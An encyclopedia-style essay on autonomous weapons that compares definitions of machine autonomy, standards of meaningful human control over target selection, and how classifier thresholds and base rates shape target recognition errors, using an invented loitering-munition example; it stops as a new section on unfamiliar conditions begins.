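# Perception, situation assessment, decision and communication in autonomous weapons, and who controls the choice of target

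## What is decision-making autonomy in a weapon?

An autonomous weapon system, as the term is most commonly used, is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch all define it roughly this way. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the "standard" view, and a UN expert group in Geneva agreed on something close to it in 2026. Weapons that fit the description have existed for decades. Most of them are defensive, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. A typical example is the American Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles heading for a ship. Crews supervise such weapons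 and let them fire by themselves when a person would react too slowly.

Roboticists say a machine has decision-making autonomy if it can compute and carry out non-trivial actions in a changing environment, within requirements that people have set, without relying on another agent while it does so. This is narrower than the word "autonomous" suggests, since many people take it to mean that a machine has a will of its own. That confusion is part of the difficulty in the debate about autonomous weapons, which states have held since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Roboticists can also split decision-making autonomy into functions and examine each one separately. For weapons, this makes it possible to ask which parts of an attack people have handed over to the machine, which is less vague and easier to answer than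 whether the weapon is autonomous.

### The French definition

In January 2020, France's armed forces minister asked the ministry's Defense Ethics Committee for an opinion on lethal autonomous weapons. The resulting *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) takes its definition of an "autonomous object" from robotics. Under this definition, the object can operate independently of any other agent, human or device. It computes and then performs non-trivial actions in changing surroundings, and everything it does complies with requirements and specifications that answer some need. Its designer and user have decided to allocate those tasks to it.

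The committee then lists what the object computes. The object recognises things and assesses the situation, which the committee together calls "perception in the broad sense". It uses this assessment to compute decisions towards a defined objective, taking constraints into account. It also communicates with people or other objects.

An autonomous weapon is independent in how it carries out a task, but not in what the task is, which is why the committee says that such a machine does not set its own rules. In philosophy, autonomy is the human ability to define one's own rules; in medicine, it is the ability to manage everyday life without help. The committee thinks that neither sense fits a weapon. A weapon's autonomy depends on automation, which depends on software whose rules were written by people, including any rule that lets the system disregard the others. The committee notes that some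 experts regard a machine that "modifies its own programming" as a contradiction in terms, since somebody must have programmed the ability to do it. Boulanin and Verbruggen reach much the same view from an engineering perspective, arguing that a control system, however complex, does only what its programming makes it do.

This seems right about authorship, but it settles much less about foresight. With machine learning, engineers choose the data and the training method, but the resulting rule is a set of statistical correlations that they may be unable to interpret. The Defense Ethics Committee concedes this, calling the correlations mostly "semantics-free", and warns that a system that keeps learning during a mission could behave in ways nobody wanted. Tracing the chain from machine back to programmer therefore identifies people who may have to answer for the weapon's conduct, but it doesn't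 show whether they could have predicted that conduct.

The committee uses this definition to distinguish lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which France renounces, from partially autonomous lethal weapon systems (PALWS). It applies the term LAWS only to a weapon whose programming allows it to change its own rules of operation beyond a set framework of use, particularly the rules on engaging targets, and to compute decisions to act without any assessment of the situation by human command. With a PALWS, commanders assess the situation and then, on their own responsibility, assign the machine tasks such as identification, classification, interception and engagement, within limits of time and space. The weapon must also have safeguards against failure, misuse, and commanders giving up their duties to assess the situation and to report. For every mission, command must set an employment framework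 that specifies the target, area, time limits, constraints and rules of engagement. Only the chain of command may change this framework.

The French definition of "LAWS" is thus far narrower than those used elsewhere. Jeangène Vilmer (2021), who sat on the committee, lists the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* among existing weapons that might count as PALWS. Many others would simply call them autonomous, and critics complain that France has renounced only weapons that nobody wanted. In July 2026, a resolution proposed in the French National Assembly still relied on the distinction between LAWS and PALWS. *Amendement N°AE9*, by the deputy Lecoq (2026), proposed removing the distinction as a source of confusion, but nobody moved the amendment.

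### Autonomy as a relation

The French text draws on robotics research that predates the opinion. Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe an autonomous agent as one that can make decisions on its own because it has its own functions for situation assessment, decision and planning. They add that autonomy is a three-part relation, in which agent X is autonomous with respect to agent Y about goal G. The idea comes from research on software agents, where Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, called autonomy "a relational and situated notion". An agent is dependent to the extent that it needs something from another agent, or from its environment, to reach a goal.

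A drone that holds its altitude in gusty wind is autonomous from its pilot about altitude, but it may still depend on the pilot for where to go and on satellites for knowing where it is. The question of whether the drone "is autonomous" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies from whom or what, and about what. Boulanin and Verbruggen reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. They prefer to speak of autonomy in particular functions, because a weapon that finds its own targets raises many more legal and ethical worries than one that only steers itself.

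On this account, complete independence from people is just one extreme of the relation between people and machines. Tessier and Dehais doubt that it is practical. They argue that algorithms cannot cope with situations outside their design, that people must make some decisions (such as military ones), and that an operator must be able to take over.

American agencies, meanwhile, wanted to measure autonomy. In July 2003 they held the first workshop of a group that would produce Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS). The participants agreed that washing machines should not score highly, but the proposed definitions varied widely. Huang, Messina and Albus record in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles* that one was "having free will" and another was a system's own ability to achieve its goals.

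The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the group's terminology, and by 2008 the definition of autonomy no longer included free will. NIST's *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008) defines autonomy as an unmanned system's own ability of integrated "sensing, perceiving, analyzing, communicating, planning, decision-making, and acting/executing" to achieve goals that come from human operators or from another system with which it communicates. This list covers all the French functions but uses more terms. A weapon could therefore satisfy the ALFUS definition while taking its orders from a second machine. The Defense Ethics Committee anticipated that case and said that one PALWS may not give another a mission that departs from the original framework unless the chain of command has validated it first.

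The ALFUS scale combines mission complexity, environmental difficulty and independence from people into one score. Tessier and Dehais object that a score combining three different things has little meaning. This is a good objection for weapons, because a middling score might describe an intricate machine under close supervision or a crude one that nobody is watching, and a commander could not tell from it which choices the machine makes.

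### Automatic or autonomous?

Robotics textbooks usually describe a machine of this kind as a sequence of three steps: sense, plan, act. Sensors collect data and software interprets them, a control system picks an action, and motors, fins or a warhead carry it out. The planning step varies most between machines. Boulanin and Verbruggen separate reactive control from deliberative control. A landmine is an extreme example of reactive control, with a single rule that it detonates if the weight on it lies between two values. More elaborate reactive systems add a model of the world, such as the floor map in a robot vacuum cleaner, but they still use fixed rules to match an action to each situation.

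A deliberative system also has a model of the world. It adds a value function, which scores outcomes by how well they serve the goal, and a planner, which searches through possible actions for a good one. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the example of the homing function of the Meteor air-to-air missile. People have already chosen the target. The software predicts the consequences of different manoeuvres and finds the quickest and most energy-efficient approach, which may be one that no engineer worked out beforehand.

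Many engineers would like to draw the line between "automatic" and "autonomous" somewhere along this range. *A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* reports a distinction made by Bruce Clough, who worked on drone autonomy for the US Air Force. An automatic system, such as an autopilot, executes its plan exactly as programmed, whereas an autonomous guidance system can choose actions without outside influence. Others distinguish the two by predictability, because anyone who knows an automated system's rules can predict its output, while an autonomous system's individual actions may surprise even people who understand its overall behaviour. But Boulanin and Verbruggen found that experts dispute the boundary, both within and between their communities, and that it is hard to measure in practice.

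Tessier and Dehais class a cruise missile as automatic, reasoning that people have made all the choices before launch. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Should some smart munitions be classified as unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)?* (2015), an opinion piece in the trade press, describes the Tomahawk cruise missile as having "autonomous systems" because it guides itself to its target with relatively little human intervention in flight. Most of this disagreement disappears once the goal is specified. The missile is autonomous from the people who fired it in following its route, but not in choosing what to hit.

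The naval mine is harder to classify. The Defense Ethics Committee treats it as mere automation, a simple mechanism in which one main sensor detects a warship and triggers one reaction. Jeangène Vilmer agrees about mines, but his reason is that autonomy involves an ability to learn and adjust, which the committee's definition of an autonomous object does not require. He also counts some air defence systems as automated, while the committee uses Phalanx as its example when it discusses who would answer for an accident with a PALWS. Lundgren and Wood point out that even a landmine is an autonomous weapon under the standard definition, which they take as a sign that the definition is too broad. A naval mine would presumably qualify by the same reasoning.

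A sophisticated weapon can leave the choice of target to a person, and a simple one can remove it. Somebody has picked the cruise missile's target, even though the missile does a great deal of computing. The mine does almost none, yet nobody picks the ship that sets it off. Whoever laid it chose a place and a trigger, and which ship it hits depends on the traffic. The mine may therefore be the more troubling weapon for anyone interested in meaningful human control, the demand that people have substantive control over the use of force.

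### The four functions in a loop

The rest of the analysis uses an invented example of a weapon that falls between these two. A crew launches a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. The crew has sent it to search a 10 km by 10 km square for one class of armoured vehicle. The example is realistic. Boulanin and Verbruggen identified loitering weapons as the only offensive type then known to be capable of acquiring and engaging targets autonomously, and noted that people set the loitering time, the area and the category of target in advance.

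Recognition, or perception in the narrow sense, turns sensor signals into detected, classified and located objects. The munition's camera produces a grid of pixel values. The software marks a patch of them as an object, classifies it as an armoured vehicle, and locates it on the map.

Situation assessment works out what the recognised objects are doing, how they relate to each other and to their surroundings, and what is likely to happen next. The label "armoured vehicle" alone doesn't show whether the vehicle is moving with a column or its crew has abandoned it, whether there are people beside it, or whether it will have reached a village by the time the munition arrives.

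The decision function selects an action based on the assessed situation, an objective and constraints. The weapon might keep searching, circle for a better view, attack, or break off because the vehicle has crossed the edge of the square. "Decision" here means that a computation selects one action over others. It does not imply the kind of judgement a soldier makes, and the Defense Ethics Committee warns against words that obscure the difference.

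Communication is the exchange of data, orders, reports and permissions among the munition, its crew and other machines. It can occur at any stage of the sequence. A second drone may send a sighting that aids recognition, an operator may report that friendly troops have moved into the square, and a commander may grant or refuse permission to strike. After launch, people can intervene only through communication.

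These functions form a loop because the action changes what the sensors pick up next. As the munition descends, the image sharpens, the classification changes and the assessment with it, and the software computes a new action. Errors also pass through the loop. If recognition labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, every later step treats it as one, and a decision function with no bugs may still send the munition into the tractor.

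In Tessier and Dehais's terms, this munition is autonomous from its crew in choosing which vehicle to strike, and when, anywhere in an area of 100 square kilometres, but not in choosing the class of vehicle or the limits of the area. Under the French scheme, it would be a PALWS as long as those limits hold and the required safeguards are in place. Software that could widen the area or add a second class of target on its own would move it towards the forbidden category.

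The French list resembles the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force officer John Boyd used to describe how one side in a fight wins by cycling through its decisions faster than the other. Frost and colleagues describe how the Air Force Research Laboratory used Boyd's four steps as the axes of an autonomy scale for drones, running from 0 for a remotely piloted vehicle to 10 for a completely autonomous one. Observing corresponds roughly to recognition, and orienting to situation assessment. But Boyd's "orient" draws on cultural traditions and previous experience, and a machine has only what its designers or training data supply of these. Boyd's loop also has no separate step for communication. The French list has no separate step for acting, which it treats as carrying out what the machine has computed.

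American forces use the find-fix-track-target-engage-assess chain for targets that may soon disappear. The steps are to find a possible target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and approve the strike ("target"), carry out the strike, and check the results. The chain describes the tasks in an attack but doesn't specify who or what does them, so different people and machines can do different steps. In the example, the munition does everything from finding to engaging, although the crew settled part of the "target" step before launch by approving a class of targets. The final "assess" step means checking the damage after the attack, not situation assessment. Someone else must do it because the munition destroys itself in the strike.

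### The rules an attack must meet

Any such attack falls under the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. The Defense Ethics Committee names distinction, proportionality and precaution among the principles in which French soldiers must be trained. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

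These duties fall on people, and they do not correspond exactly to the functions. Recognition can supply part of what distinction requires, since it helps identify the object in the square. Proportionality requires estimating who is nearby and judging how much this vehicle matters to the operation today, and the camera image does not show the vehicle's importance. Boulanin and Verbruggen consider it debatable whether anyone could, or should, put proportionality and precaution into terms that a computer can reason with.

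## What makes human control over a target choice meaningful?

If the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people, somebody must be able to carry them out even when a machine does much of the work. Requiring meaningful human control is meant to ensure this. Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, coined the phrase in 2013, and by the following year it had become a major theme of the talks in Geneva. The phrase still has no agreed definition, and several competing standards would require quite different things of the crew that sends a loitering munition into its 10 km by 10 km square.

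### Two premises

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) derive the demand for control from two premises. First, a machine applying force without any human control is broadly unacceptable. Second, a person who just presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates to do so, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the machine in any substantive sense.

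If the munition sends its crew a picture with a box drawn around a vehicle and waits for approval, an operator who approves every box without looking contributes nothing to the choice of target. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), illustrate the same failure with a person who sits in a room and presses a button that fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. This person fires the weapon but has no meaningful control over it.

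The premises rule out the extremes but leave almost everything between them undecided. This is deliberate, as Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" as a sign that further definition is needed. They propose four elements of control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context; timely human action, with the potential for timely intervention; and accountability. The munition's crew would need to know what else its software might mistake for an armoured vehicle, who lives in the square, and whether that information will still be true when the weapon attacks.

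They also insist that people exercise this control over each individual attack, because the law requires the people it binds to judge a specific military objective in the circumstances at the time. In its background paper *Key Elements of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), Article 36 concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. But the law doesn't specify how large an attack can be. An attack can include several strikes on several objects, and Article 36 worries that autonomous weapons will broaden the meaning of "attack" until a single approval covers what used to be a whole operation.

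A crew that knows six armoured vehicles are parked in the square can judge that objective before launch, but it has much less to judge if it only expects some vehicle to turn up during the next few hours. Article 36 argues that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation always mean less control. People and vehicles come and go, and the commander's intentions may change after launch. The qualification about complexity matters because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small town.

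### A standard taken from existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre start from how armed forces already use weapons. They argue that a definition of meaningful human control that excludes weapons nobody objects to is impractical and misses whatever is new about autonomy. Their main example is a 2014 statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that soldiers have lacked full awareness since at least the catapult, and that a rock cannot be recalled once thrown.

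Today's practice varies a great deal. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff and commanders may have chosen the target long before the pilot takes off. At least 30 countries own supervised defensive systems like Phalanx, whose crews do not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre think people control all of these weapons, and they extract three components from the comparison:

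- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers have made and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that the operators can control its use effectively.

The munition's crew could meet this standard without seeing the vehicle that the weapon destroys or being able to call the munition back. One officer might choose the square and another release the weapon, each answering for their own part.

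This is the most permissive of the main standards, and its appeal to precedent is weaker than it looks. A person throwing a rock picks the target first, and the rock is beyond recall for only a second or two, whereas a munition may circle for hours and pick the target itself, so the facts the crew relied on can go out of date. That is a good reason to require a way to abort for this weapon, even if earlier weapons such as arrows never had one, and Article 36 says that systems operating for longer may need it. Roff and Moyes also leave open how far current practice should set the norm, given that control over existing weapons is already limited.

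### Tracking and tracing

The standards so far list things that people should know or do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to explain what control is. They borrow from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful drug or a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon as part of the mechanism through which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

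They call the condition about reasons "tracking". The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They define this with conditionals taken from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a commander relies on a system to find out whether children are present at a target. The system tracks that fact if it would report children if they were there, and would not report them if they were not. This has to hold across a range of possible situations as well as the actual one. In their example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies with great success by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong property.

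The system's behaviour must also change when people's reasons would change. If the occupants of an armoured vehicle climbed out to surrender, the crew that launched a munition at it would have a decisive reason not to attack. But if the munition's software responds only to the vehicle's shape, it will attack anyway. One remedy is better software. Another is to change the setting, as engineers might do by giving self-driving cars a lane without cyclists. A commander could confine the munition to places and times in which such cases are very unlikely.

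The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be present during the attack. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

The same person has to understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. They all mean well and together have the necessary knowledge, but none of them controls the weapon. The result is what Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, calls a responsibility gap, a situation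 in which no moral agent is responsible.

On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants, even though the commander's reasons are bad. It seems right to separate control from good conduct in this way, though the result may seem odd, because otherwise no one could be guilty of a war crime committed with a weapon under control. A more serious difficulty is that tracking depends on which reasons are relevant and whose they are, so two people could agree about everything the munition does and still disagree about whether it is under control.

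### Control that varies with the use

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject the search for one standard that fits every weapon. They begin with three jobs that a human controller must always be able to do. The controller must be able to stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, must be someone whom a court could hold criminally responsible, and must ensure that a decision about life and death comes from a moral agent. How much involvement this takes depends on the use. They adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which looks like this for the munition:

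| Level | Division of work | What the munition's crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Finds a vehicle on the video feed and orders the strike |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses | Picks one of several vehicles that the software has marked |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve | Accepts or rejects the vehicle that the software has chosen |
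| 4 | A program selects and attacks, and a human can veto | Watches, and aborts if something looks wrong |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks on the basis of the original plan | Does nothing after launch |

"If-then" rules would set the level of human control for each use of a weapon. The conditions would include whether the weapon defends or attacks, whether its targets contain people, whether civilians are nearby, and whether it can learn, swarm or loiter. For example, a supervisor with a veto may be enough for a weapon that only defends against incoming objects in a sufficiently structured setting. Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for everything else, and only an international agreement could create an exception.

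As described so far, the running example operates at level 5, which Amoroso and Tamburrini consider incompatible with meaningful control unless the limits on space and time are so tight that a human reliably makes the targeting decision. A salvo fired at one particular line of tanks would meet this condition, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The munition in the running example loiters, searches 100 square kilometres and attacks vehicles with people inside, so under this model the crew would have to choose the vehicle themselves.

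Amoroso and Tamburrini are strict even about the British Brimstone missile, which can search for targets inside a box an operator has drawn. The missile cannot loiter, so the operator must already believe that the box contains valid targets. They call it a borderline case but still find that a link is missing between the operator and the vehicle the missile hits. An early version had only this search mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser. This is decent evidence that at least one user had its own doubts about the mode, although rules of engagement reflect the politics of a campaign as well as the law.

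Varying the level of human control with the weapon's use seems clearly better than applying a single rule to both a ship's gun and a munition over a town. But the scale shows who acts and little about how well they act. An operator at level 3 could be the person with the light bulb. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognize this and add that operators must get understandable information from the system, including its reasons for proposing a target, and must learn its limits in training. Only empirical study can show how supervisors actually behave.

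### Is the weapon the wrong place to look?

All of these standards concentrate on what happens around the weapon. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that this misses most of the control that armed forces exercise. She took part in targeting courses and exercises and spoke to more than fifty practitioners. In NATO doctrine, targeting is a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander turns political guidance into military objectives.
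2. Staff analyse, check, nominate and rank targets.
3. They match each target with a suitable weapon or other means and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units.
5. The units plan and carry out their missions.
6. Analysts assess the results.

The find-fix-track-target-engage-assess chain falls entirely within the fifth phase of NATO's targeting cycle. By then, target selection may have taken months. NATO's political leadership approves broad sets of targets before the cycle begins, and the analysis of a target such as an air defence network should ideally start in peacetime. Ekelhof reports an estimate that 85 to 90 percent of targeting is intelligence work. She concludes that selecting targets is a critical function that need not be directly connected to a weapon, and that software that sorts intelligence can affect who ends up on the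 target list more than software in a missile does.

Schraagen (2024) argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that machine autonomy is limited in a similar way to human rationality, which the economist Herbert Simon called "bounded" because people reason with simplified models of a world too complex for them. A weapon's ability to select and engage targets, which Schraagen calls platform autonomy, depends on parameters from the preceding targeting process and on legal, ethical and societal constraints. He calls this second layer mission autonomy and assigns it to people, often hundreds of them. He sees no difference in kind between a loitering munition and a guided missile, because people program the loitering munition's target parameters too. He compares looking only at what happens after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error that the whole hospital produced.

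Ekelhof and Schraagen are right that the crew's launch is a late step. Somebody had already decided that armoured vehicles were worth attacking, and somebody else that this square was a sensible place to look for them. But these decisions concern a class of vehicle, and the munition destroys a particular one. As Schraagen himself points out, "select" can mean specifying the parameters in advance or picking something that matches them after activation. People specify the parameters, but it doesn't follow that they pick the vehicle or could have known what would be standing next to it at the time.

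Those who focus on functions make several such replies. Roff and Moyes say that orders at the operational or strategic level cannot count as control over an attack, because the legal judgement has to happen at the tactical level, where the relevant facts are. Otherwise a large operation could be judged lawful while containing many unlawful strikes. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly criticise the Dutch government's view that control at the planning stage can be enough. They partly accept this view for targets that planners have identified in advance, but not for targets of opportunity, such as the vehicle in the example. Ekelhof's article is also mostly about planned targets. She says that much of it applies to faster targeting, which follows the same steps in less time, but that autonomous technology raises separate issues there.

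Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven respond to a version of the process argument from the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who claimed that following NATO's procedures would keep autonomous weapons under control. They agree that control can be exercised from a distance and through institutions, but they object that a procedure can require a commander to understand a weapon without ensuring that the commander does. The commander would have to assess the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in the place where it will be used, its resistance to hacking, the training of its operators and more, on top of everything else commanders have to consider.

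The two sides are less opposed than they appear. Ekelhof's evidence shows that there are functions to examine outside the weapon as well as inside it, including those of decision-support systems, the software that proposes or ranks targets for people. Studying the process explains where the criteria came from, but studying the functions is still necessary to explain what happened when a machine applied those criteria to a particular vehicle.

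### Command instead of control

A more recent proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), would drop the word "control". It models the relationship between people and machines on mission command, a philosophy with Prussian origins that most Western armies profess. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired outcome and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve that outcome. A machine would likewise operate freely within the commander's intent. Hepworth and colleagues argue that control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy, slows decisions down, and may depend on a continuous data link that an enemy can jam. They also deny that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to their deployment.

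Part of this objection fails because it assumes a definition of meaningful human control that other accounts don't share. Hepworth and colleagues define it as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, but Horowitz and Scharre require no intervention after launch, and tracking and tracing don't either. The point about jamming is still a valid objection to any standard that relies on a veto.

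The analogy with human subordinates is the weaker part. Mission command works because a lieutenant can understand why the colonel wants the bridge, notice when that reason no longer holds, and be imprisoned for massacring the people on it. In their table of mission-command principles, Hepworth and colleagues themselves mark mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, commander's intent and disciplined initiative as only partly applicable. The munition in the example has a class of vehicle and a set of coordinates, which convey much less than a commander's intent. The case of the programmers and the commander also shows that several people can make decisions about a weapon without any of them both understanding it and expecting to answer for it.

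### Four questions for any function

None of these standards can simply be applied to recognition, situation assessment, decision or communication taken separately, since most of them concern a weapon or an attack as a whole. The functions are easier to compare with four questions:

- Who set its criteria?
- Who can foresee its output?
- Who can correct it in time?
- Who answers for it?

These questions are a working tool for this reference and do not come from a treaty or a published standard. The question about criteria covers the planners and programmers whom Ekelhof and Schraagen emphasise. The question about foreseeing the output covers predictability and much of tracking. The question about correction covers intervention, and it includes "in time" because a veto after the explosion has no effect. The last question covers accountability and, together with the question about foresight,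 tracing.

Engineers set the criteria for the munition's recognition software when they chose the training images, and the crew narrowed them by choosing one class of vehicle. The software's testers can predict its output in scenes like those they tested, but the crew can probably predict less. An operator with a working video link might notice that the "armoured vehicle" is a tractor and call off the attack, but without a link nobody can. The commander who ordered the launch is accountable for the result, perhaps without having seen the test data.

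Human control over a target choice can be meaningful even if nobody can correct the weapon at the end. Nobody may be able to correct a missile in the last seconds before it hits a bunker, but this matters little if the commander knew what it would hit. When correction is impossible, it matters more that somebody foresaw what the weapon would do, and that person should be the one who answers for it.

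## How does a weapon recognise a target?

How much the munition's crew can foresee depends first on recognition, because the later functions work only with the objects that recognition supplies. Engineers divide recognition into several steps, and each can go wrong in its own way.

### From a signal to an object

A weapon first has to sense its surroundings. An ordinary camera records reflected light. An infrared camera records heat, so it works at night and can reveal a warm engine. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes into an image, even through cloud or in darkness. All of these sensors measure physical properties, and none measures whether a vehicle is a military objective, so the weapon has to use something measurable as a stand-in for that status.

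Detection then finds the parts of the image that may contain something of interest, and classification assigns each of them a category, such as "armoured vehicle" or "truck". *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) treats these as the two key stages of target recognition in radar images. If detection misses a vehicle, classification cannot correct the error.

Identification goes further than classification and establishes which particular vehicle this is, or whose it is. Many engineers use the word loosely to mean classification, but the difference matters. Several armies use the T-72 tank, so software that correctly labels a vehicle as a T-72 hasn't established that the tank belongs to the enemy.

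Tracking links the detections in successive frames into the path of one object. If a vehicle disappears behind trees, the software predicts where it will reappear and may start tracking a different vehicle there. The munition could then attack a vehicle that it never classified.

Many weapons also combine data from several sensors. A camera may show the right shape while an infrared sensor shows a cold engine, which suggests a wreck or a dummy.

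### Templates and learned classifiers

Software that recognises targets automatically dates from the 1970s. In the deployed systems that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed in 2017, it compared sensor readings with a stored library of target signatures. The signatures were simple: typically shape and height for tanks, speed or radio emissions for missiles, and sound for submarines. The Israeli Harpy, which attacks radars, uses a library of radar signals. An engineer can list what such a library contains and work out roughly what else would match it. But a review cited by Boulanin and Verbruggen found that matching worked reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, and that false detections rose significantly when either condition failed.

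A learned classifier is trained on examples instead of being given a signature written by a person. People label a large set of images, and a training procedure adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs agree with the labels. The network may pick up useless features as well as useful ones that no engineer would have thought of. In 2017, learned classifiers were still confined to experiments because such networks were unpredictable and training data was scarce, but some drones in Ukraine have since used them in combat.

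The two methods also treat unfamiliar objects differently. If a tractor matches nothing in the library, the template software reports no target. A standard classifier divides its score among the classes it knows, so it gives the tractor one of those labels unless engineers add a way to reject unfamiliar objects. They can reject any object that scores below a threshold, but *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) says it is often unrealistic to assume that one threshold will perfectly separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

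### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A classifier usually produces a confidence score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.9 can be read as "right nine times out of ten" only if engineers have checked the scores against actual results in similar conditions. A threshold turns the score into a yes or no.

The right threshold for accepting a detection depends on the consequences of a mistake. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used a detector to draw boxes around vehicles in their training pictures and kept every detection that scored above 0.35. A low threshold is sensible there because people checked the pictures afterwards and corrected the mistakes, whereas a munition that mistakes a tractor for a target destroys it.

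Suppose the square contains 1,000 objects the size of a vehicle, and 10 of them are of the sought type. A detector that finds 95 percent of the sought vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other objects will produce, on average, 9.5 true alarms (95 percent of 10) and 19.8 false ones (2 percent of 990). Only about a third of its alarms are right, despite the low error rates, because the other objects outnumber the targets 99 to 1.

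In general, if p is the share of objects that are of the sought type, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

share of alarms that are right = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Raising the threshold lowers both d and f. In the table, the stricter setting finds 70 percent of the sought vehicles and flags 0.1 percent of the others.

| Detection and false-alarm rates | Sought vehicles among 1,000 objects | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
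|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 2% | 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 70% and 0.1% | 10 | 7.0 | 1.0 | 88% |
| 70% and 0.1% | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 41% |
| 95% and 2% | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

With the stricter threshold, about 88 percent of alarms are correct, but the weapon misses three in ten targets. The last two rows show the same two detectors used in different places. Even the strict detector's alarms are mostly false where only one target is present, while the lenient detector's alarms are nearly all correct where half the objects are targets. A manufacturer therefore cannot state how often a weapon's alarms will be correct without knowing where the crew will use it.

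If a munition can strike only once, attacks the first object it flags, and comes across objects in random order, the lenient setting gives it roughly a two in three chance of hitting the wrong object.

Fusion can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the munition has two sensors, each with the lenient error rates, and attacks only when both detect a target. If their errors are independent, the detection rate is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, and the false-alarm rate is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. About 96 percent of alarms would then be right, and only one target in ten would be missed. Both figures are better than with the stricter threshold. But independence is a strong assumption, because a tractor with a bulky metal body and a hot engine may fool a camera and an infrared sensor together.

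### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

These error rates are invented and held constant, whereas real error rates change with the surroundings. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how much.

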